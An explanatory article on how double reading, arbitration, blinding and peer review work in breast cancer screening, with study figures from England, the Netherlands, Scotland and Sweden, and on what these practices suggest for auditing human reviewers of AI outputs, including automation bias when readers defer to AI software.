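# What double reading in radiology teaches about auditing human verdicts on AI outputs

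## What are double reading and discrepancy review?

Radiologists and other trained staff sometimes misinterpret X-rays and scans, and medicine has two long-standing ways of having someone else check their work. A reader here is anyone who interprets a medical image and records a verdict on it; in England some readers are radiographers rather than doctors. In double reading, two readers judge the same case before the decision is final. In discrepancy review, colleagues look back at finished cases and discuss any where they disagree with the original verdict. Breast screening uses both practices heavily because its readers must find the few cancers among X-rays of apparently healthy women. Fewer than 1% of UK screening images show signs of cancer, according to Zhang's 2026 report for the news agency Xinhua, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*.

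Organisations that pay people to judge AI outputs now face a similar problem. Those people also make mistakes, and someone has to decide how to find the mistakes and what to tell the people who made them.

### One mammogram, two readers

Suppose a 56-year-old woman goes for routine breast screening in England, where the National Health Service (NHS) invites women every three years from age 50 until they turn 71. A mammographer takes two X-rays, or mammograms, of each breast. Under the programme's *Breast screening pathway requirements* (2025), two readers must assess every examination. The first reader sees nothing suspicious and marks the woman as normal. The second notices a small irregular patch in the left breast and wants further tests.

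The two verdicts now differ, which is called a discrepancy whichever reader is wrong. The case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a small group decides. The arbitrator sides with the second reader, and the service calls the woman back. In screening this is called recall, which is unrelated to the machine-learning measure of the same name. At the assessment clinic, staff examine the breast, take more images and use a needle to take a small tissue sample from the patch. The biopsy shows cancer. Specialists from several disciplines meet, agree on the result and refer the woman for treatment.

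The biopsy is the reference standard, meaning the best available evidence of the true answer. The arbitrator's verdict was only a third opinion on the same four pictures. Where no biopsy or later outcome exists, researchers often use an expert panel's decision, which is weaker evidence but may be the best they can get.

Women whom the readers pass do not have a biopsy, so a missed cancer stays hidden until it causes symptoms or shows up at a later screen. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between two scheduled screens in a woman whose last result was normal. The NHS guidance on the subject, *Breast screening* (2024), puts the numbers for England at about nine cancers found at screening and three interval cancers for every 1,000 women screened. If one assumes, purely for the arithmetic, that the service recalls 40 women in every 1,000, the results look like this:

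| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 9 | 31 | 40 |
| Not recalled | 3 | 957 | 960 |
| Total | 12 | 988 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the readers flag, here 9 of 12, or 75%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that they pass, here 957 of 988, or about 97%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are diseased, here 9 of 40, or 22.5%. Because cancer is rare among the women screened, a reader can be right about nearly all the healthy women and still be wrong about most of the women she recalls.

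The 75% figure counts every interval cancer as a miss. Reviewers who re-examine the earlier mammograms find no visible cancer in about 80% of these cases. In another 13%, the changes were so subtle that most readers would have passed them as normal. Most readers would have caught the cancer in only the remaining 7%, and counting just those cases as misses raises sensitivity to about 98%. Both figures are defensible, because the 75% measures screening as a whole, including tumours that no mammogram could have shown at the time, while the 98% measures how well people read the images. Neither includes slow-growing cancers that readers passed as normal and that were found only at the next screen.

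### The forms a second look takes

Double reading is usual in European breast screening. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* make a conditional recommendation for it over single reading, with consensus or arbitration when the readers disagree. By contrast, Solveig Hofvind, who headed Norway's screening programme, and the radiologist Christoph Lee described the United States as still having a "single-reader paradigm" in a letter quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?*

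Double reading procedures vary. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes three ways Dutch screening settles a discrepancy: the second reader looks again, knowing the first reader's decision; the two readers try to reach consensus; or an independent third reader arbitrates. British services differ in whether the second reader can see the first reader's verdict. If they can't, it is called a blinded second reading. Of the five UK services whose records were used in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, only one used blinded second readings. Two of the five sent all recalls to arbitration, and the other three sent only disagreements.

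Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, point out that double reading roughly doubles the human labour in a process where nearly all examinations are negative. This has prompted interest in giving part of the work to software. Zhang reported that EDITH, a British trial that began in November 2026 and should enrol almost 700,000 women, will test whether one radiologist with AI support could be enough for some of the images. The European Commission currently advises against replacing double reading with a single reader and AI, based on evidence it rates as very low in certainty.

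Discrepancy review, such as the review of interval cancers, starts after the decision. Under the *Breast screening* guidance, at least two reviewers independently examine the earlier mammogram before they see the images from the time of diagnosis. They then check whether anything they noticed matches the site of the tumour. They call the original reading unsatisfactory only if the cancer was obvious and all of them would have recalled the woman. If they disagree, or if the cancer is obvious only in hindsight, the case counts as satisfactory "with learning points".

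Most of radiology has no such stream of later diagnoses to work from. The ideal check would compare every report with what eventually happened to the patient, but this takes too long and needs too many staff, and so agreement between radiologists became the accepted substitute, as *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* explains. The best-known American scheme of this kind is RADPEER, which the American College of Radiology has run since 2002. It adds little to the day's work. A radiologist who reads a new scan will often look at the patient's earlier images of the same area, and in doing so forms an opinion of the earlier report. American College of Radiology's *RADPEER* page describes how the radiologist turns that opinion into a score. The current scale, in the American College of Radiology's *Radpeer Data Dictionary*, has five values:

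| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The reviewer agrees with the earlier interpretation |
| 2a | An understandable miss, unlikely to matter clinically |
| 2b | An understandable miss, likely to matter clinically |
| 3a | A finding that radiologists should get right most of the time, unlikely to matter clinically |
| 3b | A finding that radiologists should get right most of the time, likely to matter clinically |

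The number records how excusable the miss was, and the letter records how much it matters. If a colleague had scored the first reader's verdict on the patch in the left breast, the letter would have been b, because the patch was cancer. The choice between 2 and 3 would have depended on what the colleague thought a competent reader should see, and the reliability of such scores is disputed. *Quality care and safety know no borders* (2007) describes scores from 1 to 4. The 4 has since been dropped, although one field in the current file format still mentions it. According to the paper, the scoring was meant to give the public, insurers, the certifying board and the government the documented proof they wanted that radiologists were performing with skill and safety. It also let individual radiologists compare themselves confidentially with their peers.

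Peer learning grew out of dissatisfaction with that mixture of aims. *Practical Suggestions on How to Move From Peer Review to Peer Learning* (Donnelly, Larson and colleagues, 2018) argues that traditional peer review makes colleagues into judges, whereas learning needs them as coaches, and that judging tends to dominate when one programme attempts both. In the model it proposes, radiologists submit cases that others could learn from, without scoring them. A case may be a "great call", a correct finding that another radiologist could easily have overlooked, or a "learning opportunity". The original reader hears about it in confidence, and the group discusses the most instructive cases anonymously at a conference. The approach has spread quickly. In a survey with over a thousand responses from members of the American College of Radiology, 53% said they used peer learning, according to the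 Radiological Society of North America's article *The Value of Peer Learning for Radiologists Across the Globe*. The College plans to replace RADPEER with a product that combines scored review and peer learning, which it was still advertising as "launching soon" in late November 2026.

British radiologists have their own version, called Radiology Events and Learning Meetings (REALMs). A Leeds radiologist quoted by RSNA says 97% of UK hospitals hold them. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for Radiology Events and Learning Meetings (REALMs)* (2026), a draft for consultation, would have each department hold at least six a year. Every reader would attend at least half of them and submit at least one case a year. The cases are anonymous, and the College forbids scores and grades to keep the meetings educational. It also wants a "firewall" that keeps REALM records out of complaints,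 investigations and performance reviews. Hospitals must still investigate harm and inform patients, but outside these meetings.

### Correcting, measuring and teaching

A second look can correct the first reading, help estimate how often readers err, or teach the reader something. A department that does one of these may not be doing the others, as the case of the woman with the patch in her left breast shows.

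In her case the second reader and the arbitrator corrected the decision. But unless someone tells the first reader what the biopsy showed, they may go on passing similar patches for years. Counting discrepancies like this one also doesn't give a service its error rate, because a cancer that both readers miss produces no discrepancy, and a discrepancy may be a false alarm by the second reader.

Suppose both readers pass the mammogram as normal, and the woman finds a lump fourteen months later. The service correctly records an interval cancer and adds it to the rate it reports, but this comes too late to bring her diagnosis forward. Whether the readers learn anything from it depends on the feedback they get. At their annual appraisal, English readers discuss their own recall rate, positive predictive value, cancer detection rate and rate of discrepant cancers, according to the NHS's *Guidance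 for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* (2024). This is audit feedback, meaning summary statistics on a person's past performance, often beside those of peers. A reader could learn from it that she misses more cancers than her colleagues do, but not what she misses. Case-level feedback would show her the mammogram again, with the correct answer and the reason for it.

A review can also succeed only at teaching. Suppose a colleague brings the missed cancer to a learning meeting, and the first reader spots such patches from then on. This does not help the woman, and the department cannot work out an error rate from the meeting because the organisers chose instructive cases. Teaching and measuring errors need different cases. An error rate needs a random sample, but Donnelly and colleagues found that random audits rarely turn up the serious errors from which people learn most; those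 come from referring doctors, pathology reports and complaints. A department that wants to do both will probably need to collect cases for each separately.

Seeded cases avoid part of the difficulty. A seeded case is one with a known answer that a supervisor places among ordinary work. For example, a supervisor can add an old mammogram with a proven cancer to the morning's pile to measure cleanly whether the reader flags it. The reader can also learn from the case if the supervisor reveals the answer afterwards. The exercise doesn't correct any patient's diagnosis, since the woman was diagnosed long ago.

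### People who judge AI outputs

An output reviewer is a person who judges whether an AI system's output is correct, safe or acceptable. A reviewer may mark a chatbot's answer to a tax question as right or wrong, decide whether a reply to a distressed teenager was harmful, or accept or reject an AI agent's code change. Some verdicts stop a bad output before it does damage. Others go into safety statistics or the data developers use to train the next system, where a reviewer's habitual error can affect much more than the case being judged.

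Reviewing AI outputs resembles screening in several ways. Where faults are rare, a reviewer passes one sound output after another. The measures from the table above apply directly, with sensitivity as the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer flags and specificity as the share of sound ones that she passes. Some errors also surface late. A defective code change that an engineer accepts may cause a failure months later, much as an interval cancer appears between screens. The main reason to look to radiology is that radiologists have worked under these conditions for decades, and a biopsy or a later diagnosis has confirmed or refuted large numbers of their verdicts.

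It is less clear how far that experience applies, and this may well vary with the kind of verdict. An expert can look up the correct answer to the tax question, and engineers can run tests on the code. No test comparable to a biopsy can settle the verdict on the harmful reply. Reviewers compare the reply with a written policy, which two careful people may understand differently, and the nearest thing to a reference standard is a panel of experts who have discussed the case.

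Radiologists who use AI tools already both read the image and judge the software's output. The Royal College of Radiologists has drafted an annex for them, with separate categories for a radiologist who rightly overrides the software, one who overrides it when it was correct, and one whose judgement it has unduly influenced. The College also warns that the true answer may not be known at the time, which applies to most output review.

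## Does a second reader make the final decision more accurate?

In English breast screening, about one in eleven of the cancers that screening finds are cancers that only the second reader flagged. The figure comes from *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018), a study led by Sian Taylor-Phillips of the University of Warwick. Her team used a year of routine records on 805,206 women at 33 centres, which took part in a trial called CO-OPS. Doctors diagnosed 7,055 cancers in these women, and in 627 cases only the second reader had wanted a recall. The team also worked out how many women the centres would have recalled under simpler rules:

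| Rule | Women recalled | Share of women screened |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the first reader's verdict | 38,295 | 4.76% |
| Recall if either reader wants it | 49,857 | 6.19% |
| Two readers with arbitration (actual practice) | 32,863 | 4.08% |

In practice, double reading led to 5,432 fewer recalls than the first readers wanted, and it still caught cancers that they had missed. This is unusual because a reader normally has to recall more women to miss fewer cancers.

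### How arbitration can raise detection and lower recall

Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, give the counts needed to follow the process step by step. They took the 401,682 women in CO-OPS whose second reader did not know the first verdict. Adding their figures for first and later screens gives this table:

| | Second reader recalls | Second reader passes |
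|---|---|---|
| First reader recalls | 12,667 | 7,896 |
| First reader passes | 6,366 | 374,753 |

With only a first reader, the service would recall all 20,563 women in the top row. The second reader flags another 6,366, and recalling them too would bring the total to 26,929. Instead, the service sends all 14,262 disagreements to arbitration, covering these 6,366 women and the 7,896 whom only the first reader wanted to recall. The centres finally recalled 15,979 women, so if every agreed recall stood, only 3,312 of the disagreements (23%) ended in a recall. The true share is a little higher if arbitrators also overturned some agreed recalls, as they can at some centres.

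The recall rate falls because the second reader can challenge the first reader's doubtful recalls. It drops below the first reader's own rate whenever arbitrators dismiss more recalls made only by the first reader than they accept from the second reader alone. Detection rises if the recalls they accept from the second reader include more cancers than the recalls they dismiss from the first. If the two readers contribute about equally to the disagreements, arbitrators can lower recall and raise detection by accepting more than half of the cancers and fewer than half of the false alarms.

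The Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Improving ACRs* suggests that a second reader who looks only at scans the first reader passed will probably raise recalls, while one who looks only at scans the first reader marked abnormal will probably lower them. English double reading covers both groups, and the net effect on recalls depends on the arbitrators. The NHS's *Arbitration guidance* treats arbitration as a different skill from ordinary reading, and one that requires particularly good specificity.

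Arbitrators also dismiss some real cancers, which the figure of 627 does not take into account. In the data from Quinn and colleagues, at least one reader flagged 3,931 women whose cancer was diagnosed at that screen, before the next one or at the next one. Only 3,539 of them were diagnosed at the screen itself. Not all of the other 392 were missed opportunities, because a reader may have flagged the wrong spot or the tumour may not have existed yet. But the first reader alone had flagged 3,513 women in this group, almost as many as the whole procedure diagnosed. The net gain in cancers detected therefore lies between almost nothing, if recalling all 3,513 would have uncovered their tumours, and the one in eleven implied by the figure of 627. The gain is probably well above the lower limit, but the reduction in recalls is more certain.

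British services can roughly check this using an audit standard from the Royal College of Radiologists, under which cancers that only one reader picked up should make up 5% to 15% of all cancers detected. A figure outside that range may mean that individual readers are missing too many cancers, or that arbitrators are sending too many women with cancer back to routine screening.

### A Dutch region without arbitration

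*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) studied a region of the Netherlands where women were recalled if either reader wanted it. Thirteen radiologists, each reading at least 10,000 mammograms a year, double-read 99,013 examinations between July 2013 and January 2015. The first reader recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second reader recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer.

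Of the 2,928 women the first reader recalled, 616 (21%) were found to have cancer. The second reader recalled another 612, of whom 82 (13%) were found to have cancer. The remaining 530 had a false alarm, although about 69% of the 612 needed only further imaging and no biopsy.

We should expect a lower yield from the additional recalls, because the first reader has already picked out the obvious cancers and two experienced readers disagreed on every additional case. A service's recall rate before arbitration also matters. The Dutch region recalled 3.6% of women without arbitration, fewer than the English centres recalled with it. A service that recalls so few women can perhaps accept every extra recall without arbitration, which is more useful where readers recall many.

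In the Dutch series, the mammographers who took the images also noted whether they would recall each woman. A supervising radiologist then reviewed the cases that a mammographer would have recalled but both radiologists had passed. This led to 22 more recalls and six more detected cancers, a yield of 27%. These numbers are small, but they fit the English finding that an extra opinion works well when someone reviews the disagreements.

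### The single reader nobody observed

In both countries, the researchers compared double reading with a hypothetical single reader, treating the first reader's verdict as what a sole reader would have decided. But the first readers knew that a colleague would look at the same images. Taylor-Phillips's team acknowledged, in a passage quoted by the news site Radiology Business, that readers working alone "may operate at a different standard or recall threshold". Coolen and colleagues likewise could not be sure that their radiologists would read the same way without a second reader.

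A different threshold alone could not explain the English result, in which arbitration lowered recalls without an apparent loss of cancers. A sole reader who became more cautious would find more cancers but also recall more women, and one who became less cautious would do the opposite. But people may look harder when nobody will check them, which could improve both measures. Only a study in which some readers work alone can settle whether they do, and the AI trials discussed below come closest.

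### Are the extra cancers worth finding?

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never harm the woman in her lifetime. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes her to treatment for no benefit. In England, the extra cancers found by second readers seemed more likely to be overdiagnosed than those flagged by first readers. About 31% were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts, compared with 22% of the cancers that first readers flagged. The invasive ones averaged 14.2 mm across, compared with 16.7 mm, and fewer had reached the lymph nodes. In the Dutch series, 59% of the invasive cancers found by the second reader were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those found by the first.

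One reply is that screening exists to find cancers while they are small. Two readers will usually agree on a large tumour, so the tumours that only one of them notices will tend to be small, whether or not they are dangerous. Also, most of the extra English cancers were not of the mildest kind. About 70% were invasive, and Yee's *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?* reports that two-thirds of the invasive ones were of the middle or highest grade.

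Interval cancers, which cause symptoms before the next screen, are a better test because double reading would not reduce their number if it found only harmless tumours. The European Commission's reviewers pooled three studies and estimated 172 interval cancers per 100,000 mammograms with double reading, compared with 220 with single reading. All three studies date from the era of film mammography. The reviewers found no estimates for deaths from breast cancer. When their panel voted on the size of the benefit, ten members called it small, nine called it moderate and one abstained.

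Interval cancer figures can also depend on an assumption. A Spanish study of 28,636 women, *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, gives 16 interval cancers for double reading and 27 for single reading. Double reading found 148 cancers at screening, 11 more than the 137 found by single reading. The 27 equals the 16 interval cancers that occurred plus those 11, so the calculation apparently assumes that every extra cancer would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next screen. If some of the 11 were overdiagnosed, the benefit is smaller. The evidence suggests that double reading finds some cancers earlier, but it doesn't show how many of the women with those cancers are better off.

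### Double reading outside screening

In most hospital radiology, the patient already has symptoms or an injury, and a false alarm can lead to the wrong treatment. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) covers 46 studies of this kind of radiology, excluding mammography and screening. Discrepancy rates ranged from 0.4% to 22%.

Second readers who specialised in the relevant part of the body generally changed more reports than ordinary colleagues. But the type of case seems to matter at least as much, because the highest and lowest rates both came from studies with specialist second readers. Neuroradiologists who checked 1,081 emergency head scans found significant errors in only four. Paediatric radiologists who reviewed 773 cases referred to a children's hospital had major disagreements with 22% of the original reports. When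 specialists changed a report and a final diagnosis was available, their version was more accurate in 90% of the paediatric cases and in 84% of cases in a large neuroradiology study.

Results are weaker when the second reader has similar expertise to the first. In one study of lung cancer on chest X-rays, a single reader had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 92%. Counting a case as positive if either of two readers flagged it raised sensitivity to 46% but cut specificity to 87%. When the two looked together and agreed on a verdict, sensitivity was 37%. In a study of colon CT scans, adding a second reader raised the number of cancers found from 11 to 12 and the number of false positives from five to ten. Adding a third opinion worked better in a 1978 experiment, in which eight radiologists independently read 100 chest X-rays. Letting a third reader's verdict decide each disagreement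 reduced errors by 37%.

Norwegian hospitals double-read much of their ordinary work. AuntMinnieEurope's *Can double reading ever be viable in daily practice?* (2016) describes a study by Peter Lauritzen, a radiologist at Akershus University Hospital, and his team. They compared the preliminary and final reports of 1,071 abdominal CT scans, and surgeons judged the changes clinically important in 146 reports (14%). Three of these changes were critical, including two leaks after bowel surgery, and 35 were major. The other 108 affected only follow-up or further tests, and Lauritzen thought they typically reflected differences in judgement rather than a clear error by either reader. A companion study of 1,023 chest scans found important changes in 9%.

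These percentages probably overstate what a second reader would add to an average scan, because the first radiologist chose which cases to send for a second reading and presumably picked the harder ones. The surgeons also rated how much each change mattered, not whether it was correct. The added workload is clearer than the benefit. Lauritzen cited an estimate that double reading took up 20% to 25% of consultants' working hours in Norway.

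The number of second readings needed to find one extra cancer varies widely between tasks. It was about 1,280 in English breast screening and about 1,210 in the Dutch series. Health Imaging's *Two heads not better than one* describes a lung cancer screening study in which it was 7,557, or 253 working days for a radiologist. The second reader in that study found more nodules, but the largest or most suspicious nodule already determined the result, so the extra ones rarely changed it. The study was too small to measure the effect on cancer detection precisely.

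### Which readers should work together?

English guidelines recommend pairing readers who recall few women with readers who recall many, so that they balance each other, and pairing inexperienced readers with experienced ones. Gommers, Abbey and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing the pairs of radiologists that double read screening mammograms*, tested the idea of balance on 3.6 million examinations from Sweden, England and Norway. They sorted readers by whether they found many or few cancers and whether they flagged many or few women, then estimated the results of six rules for pairing similar or opposite readers.

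None of the six pairing rules did significantly better than random pairing. In England, the rules gave between 8.9 and 9.4 detected cancers per 1,000 examinations, and random pairing gave 9.1. This is probably because a service has to use all its readers. Putting two strong readers together makes a strong pair but leaves weaker readers to work with each other, so the average hardly changes. The researchers counted a case as flagged if either reader flagged it, so they did not test whether some pairs give arbitrators disagreements that are easier to settle.

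Who the readers are seems to matter more than how a service combines their readings. In an earlier Dutch study, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (2009), two of the eight radiologists were breast specialists, and those two found 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader caught. Professional background matters less. *Performance of Radiologists and Radiographers in Double Reading Mammograms* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) found no difference between radiographers and radiologists in the UK programme. Of the women recalled by readers with more than ten years' experience, 17.5% had cancer, compared with 14.9% of those recalled by readers with five years or less.

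### When AI takes over part of the work

The strongest evidence on replacing some second readings comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to either ordinary double reading or screening with AI. In the AI group, software estimated each woman's risk, sent her images to one or two radiologists based on that estimate, and marked suspicious areas for them. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of these examinations went to a single reader.

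Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the group without AI, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported screening would be acceptable if its rate was no more than 20% higher. The rate was an estimated 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported screening met the criterion, but the reduction could be due to chance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI.

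These figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Most of the additional tumours would therefore not have caused symptoms within two years. Some may have become dangerous later and others may have been overdiagnosed, so the question about the second reader's extra cancers also applies to the software's.

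MASAI also partly answers the objection about the imaginary single reader, because its radiologists actually read most examinations alone. Single reading did no detectable harm when software chose the cases and marked the images. The trial does not show that one reader without AI would do as well, or that women at high risk do not need a second reader, since the researchers kept two readers for that group.

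Another option is to use the software as the second reader for everyone. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this on past mammograms from two London centres. They combined the original first reader's verdict with a Google system's, and 22 human readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the cases that each centre's rules required. The analysis covered 45,602 women, after some cases that the software couldn't handle were excluded. Final sensitivity and specificity were no worse than with two human readers, and estimated reading time fell by 40%. But arbitrations rose by 53%, and more than doubled at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements.

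Arbitration also cancelled much of what the software might have added. Before arbitration, the first reader or the software had flagged 32% of the women who later had interval cancers, against 15% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 9% and 6%. The arbitrators overruled the software on 93 women who had cancer or were later diagnosed with it. They had reason to be sceptical, because they also rightly overruled it on 2,307 women without cancer. Of the 84 women with cancer whose tumour location was on record, the software had marked entirely the wrong place in 36. It also did not compare the images with the woman's earlier mammograms, which the arbitrators could do.

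Together, the two studies suggest that software can replace many routine second readings. The remaining human judgement is then concentrated in disputed cases, where a second opinion affects the outcome most. The EDITH trial should provide a larger test. It will cover 30 screening sites, according to *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026).

### Did either reader get better?

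None of these studies can show whether individual readers become more accurate, because they compare verdicts on the same cases, or final decisions in two groups of women, and do not track each reader's accuracy over time. If the first reader learned from her misses, the second reader would find fewer extra cancers, which could make double reading look less useful.

To detect improvement, a study would have to follow the same readers over time and check their own first verdicts against biopsies and later diagnoses. In the Dutch region, a supervising radiologist went through all the recall decisions with the mammographers every six weeks as training, but Coolen and colleagues reported pooled results for the whole period, which cannot show whether anyone's reading changed. Research from 2012 found that fewer than 10% of radiology departments in Norway recorded their discrepancies. Lauritzen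 warned that without systematic discussion of discrepancies, radiologists were "likely to make the same mistakes over".

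## Does it matter whether the second reader has seen the first verdict?

When two screening readers agree, many English services act on their verdict without asking anyone else. Arbitration can therefore correct an error only when the readers disagree. If the second reader can see the first verdict, she may disagree less often, and some errors will then never reach an arbitrator.

Suppose a first reader recalls a woman because of a harmless shadow. A second reader who didn't know about the recall would have passed her, and an arbitrator would probably have dismissed the recall. But a second reader who sees the recall looks for whatever worried her colleague, finds the shadow and decides that it is slightly suspicious. Because the two verdicts match, the woman goes to the assessment clinic without arbitration. Copying a pass can do more damage, because a second reader who trusts it may look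 less closely and miss a small tumour that the first reader also missed. M. J. Smith called this copying "alliterative error" in a 1967 monograph on mistakes in radiology.

### Evidence from English screening

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) looked for such copying in the CO-OPS records of 1,119,191 women at 43 centres. The screening software can show the second reader the word "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion, and it did so for 34% of the women. The first two rows of the table are estimates for a woman of average age at her first screen, and the others cover all the women.

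| | First verdict hidden | First verdict visible |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader recalls a woman the first reader recalled | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Second reader recalls a woman the first reader passed | 2.33% | 2.32% |
| Women finally recalled | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Positive predictive value of recall | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 8.8 | 8.6 |

Second readers who saw that the first reader had recalled a woman were more likely to recall her themselves, but seeing a pass did not seem to affect their decisions. In England, showing the first verdict therefore seems to add false alarms without leading to more missed cancers. Sensitivity, counting interval cancers over the next three years, was 82.4% with blinding and 82.6% without.

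After a recall by the first reader, the second disagreed in 38.6% of cases with blinding and 33.0% without, a gap of 5.6 percentage points. First readers recalled 39,407 women in the unblinded group, so as a rough estimate, blinding might have sent about 2,200 more of them to arbitration. If arbitrators had dismissed 77% of these recalls, the share implied by the counts from Quinn and colleagues, about 1,700 women would have avoided a recall. That is 0.23% of the unblinded group, close to the observed difference of 0.20 percentage points in final recall rates.

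However, the first readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.09%) than when the second reader was not (5.35%). They read first, so they had no other verdict to copy. Most centres used one method almost throughout, so the comparison is largely between different centres. Centres that blinded the second reader may have had more experienced readers or screened a different population. First readers may also act differently when they know that a colleague will see their decision.

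The researchers adjusted for the centre, the reader and the woman's age and screening history, and the difference in recall remained. They also found a similar difference among 179,573 women at six centres that used both methods. Even at those centres, nobody assigned blinding at random. The first reader chose the setting and the second could change it, so the readers who preferred to work blinded may have differed from the rest.

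The evidence that second readers copy recalls is stronger than the evidence that blinding improves screening results. Second readers at the blinded centres recalled fewer of the women whom the first reader had recalled, but not fewer of those whom the first reader had passed, so a general reluctance to recall does not explain the difference.

### A Dutch comparison without arbitration

Readers in the south of the Netherlands alternated between blinded and unblinded reading month by month from 2009 to 2011. This makes differences between centres a less likely explanation of the results. The service recalled every woman on whom the two readers disagreed. In a follow-up study, a third radiologist looked at the disagreements again to estimate what arbitration would have done. Cooper and colleagues summarise both sets of results:

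| Procedure | Women recalled | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded, every disagreement recalled | 3.3% | 83.1% |
| Unblinded, every disagreement recalled | 2.9% | 75.5% |
| Blinded, with arbitration afterwards | 2.2% | 76.0% |
| Unblinded, with arbitration afterwards | 2.3% | 72.7% |

Without arbitration, blinding the second reader to the first verdict raised sensitivity from about 76% to 83% and reduced interval cancers from 2.1 to 1.5 per 1,000 women, but it also led to more recalls and false alarms.

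One reader's recall was enough in the Dutch system, so a second reader who copied a recall could not have changed the outcome. The lower sensitivity of unblinded reading must therefore have come mainly from second readers who saw a pass and let it stand, which English second readers apparently did not do. One possible reason is that a Dutch reader's objection to a pass meant the woman was recalled, whereas an English reader's objection only led to another opinion. Neither study tested this explanation.

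The Dutch figures also show that a service detects extra cancers through blinding only if its arbitrators recognise them. Disagreements made up 57% of recalls with blinding and 29% without it, so blinding gives arbitrators much more to decide. When the third radiologist settled those cases, sensitivity fell back to 76%, about the same as in unblinded reading without arbitration, although with fewer recalls. That figure may understate how well real arbitrators would do, since the third radiologist worked from old cases and no patient depended on the answer.

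European guidelines used to recommend blinding, but the current edition makes no recommendation except for research studies. Cooper and colleagues recommend blinding for services that arbitrate disagreements, and the English and Dutch results support that recommendation. Blinding may reduce false alarms in services with arbitration and missed cancers in services without it.

### Should a novice see an expert's verdict?

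A second reader may have good reason to give weight to the verdict of a colleague with twenty years' experience. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) covers 83,265 cases that 11 readers in north-east Scotland read in various pairs. The second reader began without seeing the first verdict but could choose to see it, along with the first reader's name.

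The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The average was 0.58, but individual pairs of readers ranged from 0.21 to 0.96. Agreement was higher when the first reader had more experience than the second, and lower when the first had less.

Four of the ten readers the researchers could test agreed with the same partners at different rates depending on who read first. This suggests that second readers were looking at the first verdict and deferring to some colleagues more than others, although the researchers could not tell who had looked. Experienced first readers may make decisions that others find easy to agree with, but skill alone would not easily explain why the reading order mattered.

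The study found no link between a pair's agreement and the number of cancers it detected. This is only weak evidence that deference does no harm. Some pairs had read as few as 118 cases, in which we would expect about one cancer. The researchers also did not count interval cancers, so their figures would leave out any tumour that both readers missed.

De Vries and colleagues suggest that newly qualified readers could start as unblinded second readers. Each case would let the novice compare her impression with an experienced colleague's decision, without waiting months for a biopsy or a later diagnosis. This arrangement would also spare arbitrators some work. They estimate that two readers whose agreement has a kappa of 0.8 send 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to arbitration than two with a kappa of 0.4.

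But a novice who mostly follows the expert adds little protection for the woman, who in effect receives a single reading. The novice may also pick up the expert's mistakes, because the expert's verdict is an opinion and not a reference standard. A service could avoid much of this by having the novice record her own verdict before seeing the expert's. The novice could also read first. She would then have no verdict to copy, and the Scottish results suggest that her more experienced colleague would be harder to sway.

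### When the first verdict comes from software

People also defer to machines, a tendency called automation bias. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a rating supposedly made by an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

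When the suggested rating was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right answer about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%. The gap in accuracy includes any help from the correct suggestions as well as the harm from the wrong ones. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how people respond to supposed AI advice, not to a product in use.

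In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten NHS screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 cases without help and again six weeks later with commercial software. In the 14 cancer cases where the software missed the tumour, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that their gaze also settled on these images slightly less often than before. The readers apparently took an unmarked image as a verdict of "normal", even though the software was only supposed to point out places that needed attention.

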